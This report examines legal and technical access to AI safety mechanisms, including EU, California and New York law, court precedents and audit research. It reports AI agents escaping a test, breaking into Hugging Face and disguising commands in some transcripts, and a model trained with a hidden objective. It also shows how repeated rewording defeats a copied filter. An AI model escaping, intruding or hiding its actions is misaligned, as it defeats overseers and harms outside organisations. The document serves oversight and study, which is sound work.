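| Monitors | That a monitor stopped a task | What causes an alert and who reads it | Whether staged misconduct causes an alert | Which activity bypasses the monitor | Anyone can find gaps, including attackers |
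| Test results | Little about one person's case | Methods, scores and abandoned tests | Whether outsiders get similar scores | Whether the tested and released versions match | Other researchers can criticise the method |
| Frameworks and release decisions | Why a feature is unavailable | Who approved a release, and on what evidence | Whether promised safeguards seem to work | Whether promised safeguards are running | The public can compare promises with conduct |
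| Incident records | What happened to one user | Causes, dates and repairs | Whether the fault still occurs | The raw logs behind a report | Other developers can look for the same fault |

No single level of access is best for inspecting every part of a safety mechanism. An inspector could not learn from a model's weights who overruled a warning, or from an email about the warning whether the filter works.

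Testing the finished product also shows only the combined effect of the layers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a trained model answers 1 in 100 harmful requests and a filter misses 1 in 20 harmful answers. If the failures are unrelated, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer is:

`1/100 * 1/20 = 1/2,000`

But the filter may miss the same answers that get past the training, in which case the share could be as high as 1 in 100. An evaluator who can switch off one layer at a time can measure this overlap directly. An outside tester would need many more attempts and might still not know which layer had failed.

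### What the European Commission may demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to inspect all of these parts, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) describes as those trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

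Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can request access to the model through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to it, or through other technical means, "including source code".

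Article 92 does not mention weights, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows inspectors to access them. It also allows access to the computers that run the model and to the system's internal state, which inspectors may change while they use the model. They may get every level of access that the company's own employees have.

The Commission can also require a company to turn off logging of what the inspectors do, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This makes the results more trustworthy, because a developer who could see the Commission's tests might prepare the model for them. Cybergenetics, by contrast, wanted constant video recording of anyone who read TrueAllele's code.

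The Commission must give its reasons and request only access that suits the purpose of the evaluation. Unlike Corey Pickett, it does not have to show a particularised need backed by an expert.

The Commission may appoint outside experts after checking their security arrangements and any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. That check could exclude some of the best-qualified people, since private evaluators often work for the developers they assess. A company can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

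Trade secrets do not exempt a developer from these requests, but they limit what officials may do with the answers. Article 78 of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires officials to protect source code and other secrets, request only strictly necessary data, and delete it when they no longer need it. If a case against one developer relies on another company's secrets, the implementing rules normally let named outside lawyers and experts read the full documents. The Commission can also require a company to justify its confidentiality claim for each document, and may treat the material as non-confidential if the company does not.

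The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information. The fixed sum is the higher of the two only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission may keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings.

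All these powers belong to the Commission. Someone harmed by a chatbot cannot use Article 92 to see its filters, and most of what inspectors learn will stay confidential.

### The European code of practice

A voluntary code sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties, and most of these developers have signed it. Under one part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office a report on each new model.

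The report must cover nearly every part of the safety system. It includes the system prompt, all relevant test results, a description of every safety measure and its limitations, and a detailed justification for releasing the model. The AI Office also receives at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test. Five examples show little about a test with thousands of questions, but the office can ask for more.

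Developers must provide this report by the time they release the model, and may remove only what national security law requires them to remove. The office can let a developer acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late if the developer sends an interim report first. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers may leave commercial secrets out of the summary, along with anything whose disclosure would make the safeguards less effective.

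Signatories must also report serious incidents. They have two days after learning of their model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Their reports must eventually explain the cause, including any safeguard that failed or was bypassed.

The code requires independent evaluators to test a model before release unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the developer has tried and failed to find a qualified evaluator. The developer must give evaluators "adequate" access, which may include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

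"Adequate" is open to interpretation. The code accepts methods ranging from current best practice to more innovative ones, and Charnock and colleagues match these to three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can only question the model and receive minimal information about it. At the highest, they can also examine and retrain the model, and they receive comprehensive information about it. A developer could defend the lowest level for a minor update but would find it hard to justify for a much more capable model, especially because the code specifically mentions internal activity.

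After a model's release, the code requires the developer to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, again with an exception for models about as safe as an earlier one. The developer may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on security and disclosure. This gives researchers who test released models a right to publish that Nathaniel Adams did not have while a protective order covered New York's DNA software.

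### The first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office prefers to start with talks. Before the new powers took effect, the European Commission described technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and expected to continue them afterwards.

The Commission began using the powers within weeks. On 1 September 2026 it announced that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, The Star reports. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily supplied documents about their models' break-ins, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said on 14 October that the office's requests addressed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how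 models are used.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had asked for documents but had not announced a demand to test or inspect a model.

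A central legal question is whether the AI Act applies to a model that escapes during testing. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both companies' tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Applying the Act to these incidents fits its purpose better, since a model that breaks into another organisation during a test has already affected people outside the laboratory. But if a court decides that the exemption covers such tests, the Commission could lose access to records from the stage at which developers discover many dangerous behaviours.

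The office may also have too few staff to use everything it can demand. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the safety unit alone.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on publication. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year.

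With each new frontier model, developers must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, which could include models the public has never seen.

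A company may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No Californian official automatically receives the unredacted text, whereas the AI Office does under the European code.

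Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist could not obtain them the way Lighthouse Reports obtained Rotterdam's model. The definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury, so a model that escaped and broke into another company's computers might fall outside that part of the law.

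SB 53 gives no agency a general right to test a model or read its weights. It relies partly on employees to reveal what the published documents omit. A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. These protections do not cover every employee, so an engineer outside the safety teams who noticed a disabled filter might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

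The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it to resemble California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish a safety framework, but may make similar redactions to protect trade secrets and security.

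New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish annual reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office could develop more expertise than an emergency-services agency, but the law still depends mainly on what companies report.

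The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower rules, so employees must rely on Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 covers former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff, so it reaches more people than SB 53's special protections.

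Both state laws could face federal challenges. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not itself overturn any state law. That would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

### Voluntary testing before release

Much of the outside testing of frontier models has depended on invitations from developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built up a large technical staff but had no regulation to enforce. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to their major models before and after release.

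These arrangements can give evaluators more access than ordinary customers get. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that it had given the British institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of a model with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of a safety monitor. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that deeper access can improve safety mechanisms without their details being made public, though it comes from the company that granted the access.

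Such access has been uneven. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often see only the model's answers, receive information they cannot verify, and have days instead of weeks to work. The British institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European code's standard of 20 business days would have given them about four times as long.

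Developers can also influence what evaluators publish. In 2025, OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, some of GPT-5's written reasoning and answered questions about the model's training. Because some of this information was sensitive, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. Such a review can prevent the accidental release of dangerous details, but readers cannot easily tell whether it also removed criticism.

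A developer who dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back, unless a contract requires otherwise, so an evaluator who wants early access to the next model has some reason to be tactful. A government can also end the arrangement by closing its institute or changing its priorities.

Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Virkkunen pointed out that from August 2026 companies would have to provide information on request and, where necessary, access to their models. Anthropic can still choose whether to work with a private evaluator, but the Commission can now fine it for refusing access for an evaluation under Article 92.

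## Applying the cases to demands for access to AI safety mechanisms

Courts have said little about who may inspect a frontier model's filters, monitors or test results, so the older cases are the best guide to how courts are likely to rule.

### The cases compared

| Requester | Legal route | Level of access | Finding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, New Jersey | Criminal evidence | Expert inspection | Memory error that could raise a result | Worksheets to correct results |
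| Drivers, Minnesota | Criminal evidence | Expert inspection | One version could reject adequate breaths | Limits on "deficient sample" reports |
| Kevin Johnson, New York's DNA software | Criminal evidence | Expert inspection, later publication | Undisclosed function | No general review of convictions |
| Corey Pickett, TrueAllele | Criminal evidence | Court ordered expert inspection | Nothing public | Precedent in New Jersey |
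| Hunter Anderson, TrueAllele | Criminal evidence | Documents and testing | No specific fault | None |
| Eric Loomis, COMPAS | Due process | His answers and scores | Nothing about the weights | Warnings to judges |
| Carlos Flores and others, COMPAS | Civil discovery | Court ordered expert inspection | Nothing public | None known |
| Care recipients, Idaho | Due process | Documents, later open to the public | Unreliable data behind the formula | Earlier budgets restored |
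| Care recipients, Arkansas | Rule-making law | Partial, through the lawsuit | Coding errors for two illnesses | New assessment |
| Teachers, Houston | Due process | Limited expert inspection | Scores that nobody could verify | End of dismissals over such scores |
| CK, Austrian credit score | Data-protection law | Right to an explanation | Nothing public | Firmer right across the EU |
| Civio, BOSCO | Public records | Documents; court later ordered release of the code | Wrong refusals | No confirmed delivery of the code |
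| Lighthouse Reports, Rotterdam | Public records | Documents and the trained model | Large differences between groups | City had already dropped the model |
| Jean Bookout, Toyota | Civil discovery | Expert inspection | A way for the throttle to stay open | Verdict and settlements |
| News publishers, ChatGPT | Civil discovery | 20 million conversations | Nothing public | None known |
| The public, AI training data | California statute | Published summaries | Broad types of data | xAI's appeal pending |

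Expert inspection exposed specific faults in both breath-test disputes, in New York's DNA software, and in Toyota's throttle code. In Idaho and Spain, documents revealed serious problems without anyone reading the code. The software in cases marked "nothing public" in the table may still have had faults, since protective orders can stop experts from reporting what they saw.

### What helped people win access

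People often succeeded when the state had made the decision. Idaho had to justify taking away care, Houston had to justify taking away jobs, and Spain's ministry had no commercial interests to protect. But Loomis also faced the state and lost, because the judges accepted that his score had not affected his sentence. Toyota, a private company, still had to allow inspection of its code because discovery depends mainly on relevance.

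It also helps to be an identified person with much at stake, like Pickett, who faced a murder charge. But CK won a right to an explanation over a €10 phone contract, and Civio needed no personal stake.

In criminal cases, a specific request backed by an expert could win a defendant access to the code. In Minnesota, Timothy Brunner supported his request with nine exhibits and won, while Dale Underdahl offered only argument and lost. Anderson had expert support but still failed, because the federal judges thought other evidence showed that TrueAllele was reliable.

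Judges were more willing to order disclosure when they could control who saw the material. Reviewers could read Toyota's code only in a guarded room, and only eight listed lawyers could see the COMPAS models. The exception is Idaho, where care recipients rejected a confidential deal and later won inspection rights for the whole public.

These cases are a selected sample of decision software, because people rarely sue over a program that treats them well and lawyers prefer claims they expect to win. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 programs have a serious fault, and that outsiders contest 25 of the faulty programs and 25 of the 950 sound ones. Half of the contested programs are then faulty, compared with 5 percent of all programs. The cases can also leave out faulty programs, because an owner who knows about a fault has a reason to settle before anyone reads the code.

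The cases are a better guide to how courts treat a demand for access than to what an inspector would find. The outcomes suggested for the next four demands are predictions, and a new statute or unusual facts could change any of them.

### A bereaved family wants filter records and test results

Families and users continue to sue chatbot makers. In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

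The closest precedent is the Toyota litigation, in which injured people suspected that a fail-safe had not worked but could not see why from outside. If the family's claim survives an early motion to dismiss, a judge will probably order the company to produce the following under a protective order:

- the scores its filter gave the user's messages;
- the threshold and the rule for acting on a score at the time;
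- test results for similar conversations, especially long ones;
- staff messages about failures the company already knew of.

The family should ask for all the scores, because a list of alerts would leave out messages that scored below the filter's threshold. Suppose the filter scored four messages at 0.45, 0.62, 0.78 and 0.91, and acted only on scores above 0.95. The list of alerts would be empty, but the scores would show that a threshold of 0.75 would have caught two messages. Test results could then show how many harmless conversations the lower threshold would interrupt, such as one in every 200. With both figures, a jury can judge whether the company's choice was reasonable.

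The judge is much less likely to order the company to disclose the chatbot's weights, since the family mainly wants to know why the company did not act on what it knew, and documents would answer most of that. Testing a preserved copy of the filter on the same conversation would show whether the records are accurate. The expert would need to inspect the filter itself only if the test results did not match the records.

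A company can replace a filter within months and may not keep the old copy, so the family's lawyers should demand early that it preserve that copy.

### A claimant is refused a benefit by an agency that uses a frontier model

The Houston teachers' case is the closest American precedent. A court would probably require the agency either to give reasons the claimant can check or to stop relying on the model, while letting the developer keep the model's weights secret.

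The agency already holds much of what the claimant needs, including the prompts and logs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* calls access to these records "grey-box access". The claimant should also ask which version of the system produced the result.

She should not rely on the model's own account of why it refused her, because a language model can write a plausible reason that played no part in its answer. Testing can check this. Suppose the agency runs her file 100 times, changing one fact in each new set of runs:

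| File | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 70 |
| Different age | 69 |
| "Flat" instead of "caravan" as her home | 12 |

Her type of home matters far more than her age, and she can ask whether the law allows the agency to consider it. The first row also gives her grounds to complain, because the same file succeeds 30 times out of 100. Explanation, documents and testing would therefore be enough for her, and she would not need an expert to inspect the weights.

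The agency's best defence would be that an official made the decision and the model only advised. That argument helped defeat Loomis, but it failed for Uber in Amsterdam, where the judges examined what the staff had done. The claimant should ask how often officials depart from the model's advice. If they follow it in 998 of 1,000 cases, their review may be a formality. In Europe she could also request an explanation under data-protection law if the decision counts as fully automated.

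A public-records request would be a weaker route. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* argues that open-government law falls short of its own goals when governments use algorithms. The agency that receives the request is also unlikely to hold the developer's internal tests.

### A journalist requests evaluation reports held by a government institute

A request for an evaluation report would probably fail in large part, because the report may contain a private company's secrets and instructions for defeating its safeguards. Civio and Lighthouse Reports won their requests, but Civio's concerned BOSCO, which belonged to the state, and Lighthouse Reports' concerned a model file that Rotterdam had.

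A government may withhold even the rules for testing AI models, as a current American dispute shows. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. The non-profit Protect Democracy had requested the complete text on 7 August under the federal Freedom of Information Act, as the first item in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026).

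The group sued, and the government produced 132 pages in September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus says the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October, despite an agreement reached in September, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found under a narrower version of the request.

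One of the 30 records was the seven-page framework. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government withheld it under exemptions for classified national-security information, material protected by another statute, and privileged internal discussion. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* argues that the public should not have to trust hidden rules from an administration that has retaliated against AI companies before.

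Reports on particular models would be even harder to obtain, because the same Act also exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A small news site reported in June that officials had told the American testing centre to stop publishing evaluations (The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026)). If the report is right, a journalist can expect little voluntary help from the centre. Britain's institute could cite similar exemptions for national security and for information a company supplied in confidence.

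The journalist would have a better chance with a narrow request, asking only which models the institute tested, when it tested them, and which flaws the developer has since repaired. These documents would show whether the government had examined a model before its release, but judging the quality of the tests would require the methods and detailed results. Even so, a similarly limited release in Spain was enough for Civio to find wrong refusals.

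### A regulator wants to test a model and its monitors after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this a week later because its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. A regulator would want to know why the monitoring failed.

The closest precedent is the study of Toyota's throttle that NASA did for the federal car-safety regulator. NASA had the code but, according to the plaintiffs' expert, was still mistaken about the car's memory. A regulator should therefore check what a company says about its system against the system itself.

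The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was much shorter than NASA's. Three researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The terms, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gave the researchers seven questions to answer and let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report. The terms also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators could not question the main model involved.

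The investigators still learned a great deal. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, the second time to provide a more complete set of transcripts. The team had too much to read, so it relied heavily on its own AI agents, which were often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agent under investigation had disguised some of the commands it ran. A regulator would therefore need to compare transcripts with other records of what the computers did.

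METR took no payment from OpenAI, apart from about $400,000 of free model use for the research. But its team admits to worrying that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and says this worry affected decisions about drafting and redaction. A regulator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about this, because it would not need an invitation.

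In the EU, the Commission will probably get documents first and, if it insists, access to the model and its monitors under Article 92, unless the research exemption prevents it. Stanciuc reports that in October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their models' breaches had affected organisations in the EU. California's agencies have no power like Article 92's, and Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face attack did not even trigger SB 53's duty to report.

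This demand requires expert inspection. The regulator needs the preserved model, the monitor with its settings, and raw logs, and should be able to repeat the task with the monitor on and off. METR also wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned repairs would address the cause. That could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, and would require training records and saved earlier versions of the model.

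### Where frontier models differ from older software

Nobody can read a model's billions of weights the way an expert can read a program's rules. *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that software is still understandable, because people build it for a purpose and others can study its design and results. The Rotterdam journalists studied 500 decision trees this way. The approach works well for a filter, which has one job, but less well for a general-purpose model, because people use it for so many tasks that any set of tests covers only a small part of its behaviour.

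Frontier models also change often, so an inspection may be out of date by the time the expert finishes. Someone harmed by an earlier version still needs that version inspected, but inspections for anyone else require repeated access and a record of every change. New Jersey's Supreme Court required breath-test printouts to show the software version, and developers could likewise record the model, prompt and filter versions behind each answer. The case of New York's DNA laboratory shows that it is dangerous to assume a change is too small to need proper testing.

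Language models can also give different answers to the same question. An inspector can deal with this by asking many times. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 percent of attempts, 300 attempts will miss it only about 5 percent of the time:

`(1 - 0.01)^300 = 0.049`

Rarer failures require far more attempts, and deeper access can reduce that number. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to words can estimate its behaviour directly. If a three-word dangerous answer has word probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, its overall probability is:

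`0.1 * 0.05 * 0.2 = 0.001`

One run gives a figure that would take thousands of runs to estimate by ordinary sampling. However, the figure covers only that exact wording, and a model can phrase the same instructions in many ways.

Access is harder to claim when a danger threatens everyone but has not yet harmed anyone. Pickett and CK could each point to a decision about themselves, but nobody can bring a similar claim over a catastrophe that has not happened. The nonprofits suing to halt frontier development have had to argue that the threat cost them money. The court cases offer little help with such dangers, so access has to come from a statute. Legislators can grant inspection rights without requiring a victim, as they did in Spain's transparency law and Idaho's law on pretrial tools. Article 92 gives the Commission such a right.

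### Would inspection help attackers?

Developers have good reason to fear that people who understand a safeguard will find it easier to defeat. A breath-test machine has few opponents searching its code for weaknesses, but a chatbot's filter has many. Suppose an attacker keeps rewording a forbidden request, and each version has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past the filter. If the company closes the account after 20 attempts, the attacker will probably fail. With a copy of the filter, the same person could try 50,000 versions at home:

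`20 attempts:      1 - (1 - 1/10,000)^20     = 0.2%`
`50,000 attempts:  1 - (1 - 1/10,000)^50,000 = 99.3%`

Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Today's AI filters do not meet that standard. They have no separate key to change after a leak, so the developer would have to retrain or replace the filter.

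This is a strong argument against publishing filter weights, exact thresholds or unrepaired flaws. It is much weaker against showing them to a court's expert or a regulator, and none of the four demands requires publishing a working safeguard. Secrecy also creates a security risk, because outsiders cannot report flaws like those in ChatGPT Agent unless they can look for them.

A stolen model would be worse than a leaked filter, but an evaluator can work on the developer's computers without holding a copy of the weights. Some risk of copying would remain even if developers refused inspectors. Goyal and colleagues point out that people with ordinary customer access can already extract training data and train an imitation on a model's answers.

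Companies also worry that evaluators will take what they learn to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had this fear about outside staff working in their offices. The companies and evaluators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Northpointe raised similar fears about Cynthia Rudin in the New York parole case, but did not persuade the judge. A temporary ban on working for a competitor would be reasonable. Constant observation is harder to justify, because it could show the company which weaknesses the evaluator was looking for.

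Control over the final report is a harder issue, because the details a company considers secret may be the ones a reader needs to judge the risk. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies publicly promised evaluators independence in September but still wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details and lets reviewers say when it has made large cuts.

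That last practice is a useful minimum. METR's report on Hugging Face opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers can then tell that something was removed, though they still have to trust the evaluator about what it was.

### Kroll and colleagues on source code

*Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and six colleagues, argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a decision-maker to account.

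Disclosing source code is insufficient partly because programs can be too complex to analyse fully. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can predict everything about every program's behaviour from its code. A trained model's code also omits what the model learned. Readers may also be unable to tell whether the agency used the disclosed code in real cases.

The authors think code is often unnecessary because cryptography can prove some facts about a secret program. In simplified form, an agency could proceed as follows:

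1. Before deciding any cases, the agency combines the program with a secret random number and calculates a short fingerprint, `c = hash(program, random number)`. It publishes *c*, which reveals nothing useful about the program but fits no other program the agency could find.
2. When it decides a case, it records the applicant's data and the result.
3. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces others a statement is true without revealing why. The statement is that the program behind *c*, given this applicant's data, produces this result.
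4. If a court later orders disclosure, the judge can recalculate *c* and confirm that the agency has handed over the right program.

This would stop an agency from secretly using different rules for different people. It could also have shown whether scientists had validated the version of TrueAllele used against Pickett. But it would not have exposed New Jersey's memory error or New York's undisclosed function, because both programs applied their faults consistently. The paper also proposes that designers build in requirements and prove that the program meets them, but this works only for requirements someone has thought of.

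Kim's *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) adds that bias often comes from society rather than the code, so technical guarantees cannot rule it out. She defends checking a program's effects on different groups. Journalists checked COMPAS and Rotterdam's model this way.

The cases support the claim that code is insufficient more strongly than the claim that it is unnecessary. New Jersey's code reviews missed an important routine, and Rotterdam's code revealed little without the model file. But the defence in New York needed the code to identify the undisclosed function.

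For frontier AI, a published fingerprint could help show that the model an inspector tested is the one the company released. The proofs are less practical, because producing one takes far more computing power than running the model.

### What auditors found with different access

Research on frontier audits supports matching the level of access to the question. In the tests for cheating and lying by Goyal and colleagues, where 0.5 is chance, the benefit of deeper access varied considerably:

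| Auditor's question | Outputs only | Fullest access |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer substitute the response to a different input? | 0.50 | About 0.69 on average |
| Is the language model Mistral 24B lying? | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Is the language model Gemma 27B lying? | 0.91 | 0.99 |

For the first question, the researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers. Seeing the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, and the inner layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it kept traces of the original query that later layers had lost. In the lie tests, most of the benefit usually came from the layer nearest the output. A court order that named the same layer for every audit could therefore give an inspector the wrong one.

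The results for Mistral and Gemma show that the same access can be much more useful on one model than on another. Without access to inner layers, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 improved lie detection by about 0.17 on average. A developer that refuses such access could therefore offer more queries as a partial substitute.

The detectors did worst on unfamiliar lies when models chose a different answer under pressure, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Adding more transcripts of the original kind often made them slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies. A regulator who tests monitors after an incident should therefore include misconduct that the developer did not use to build them.

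In a 2025 exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This result supports giving expert inspectors more access than ordinary customers get, but the exercise involved only one model and four teams. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, its failure does not show how much the weights alone would have helped.

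Training data and company records may matter as much as the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that outsiders rarely get such material, and that developers decide when they do. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a developer's internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that controlled tests miss. A regulator investigating an incident should therefore collect users' reports as well as the company's records.
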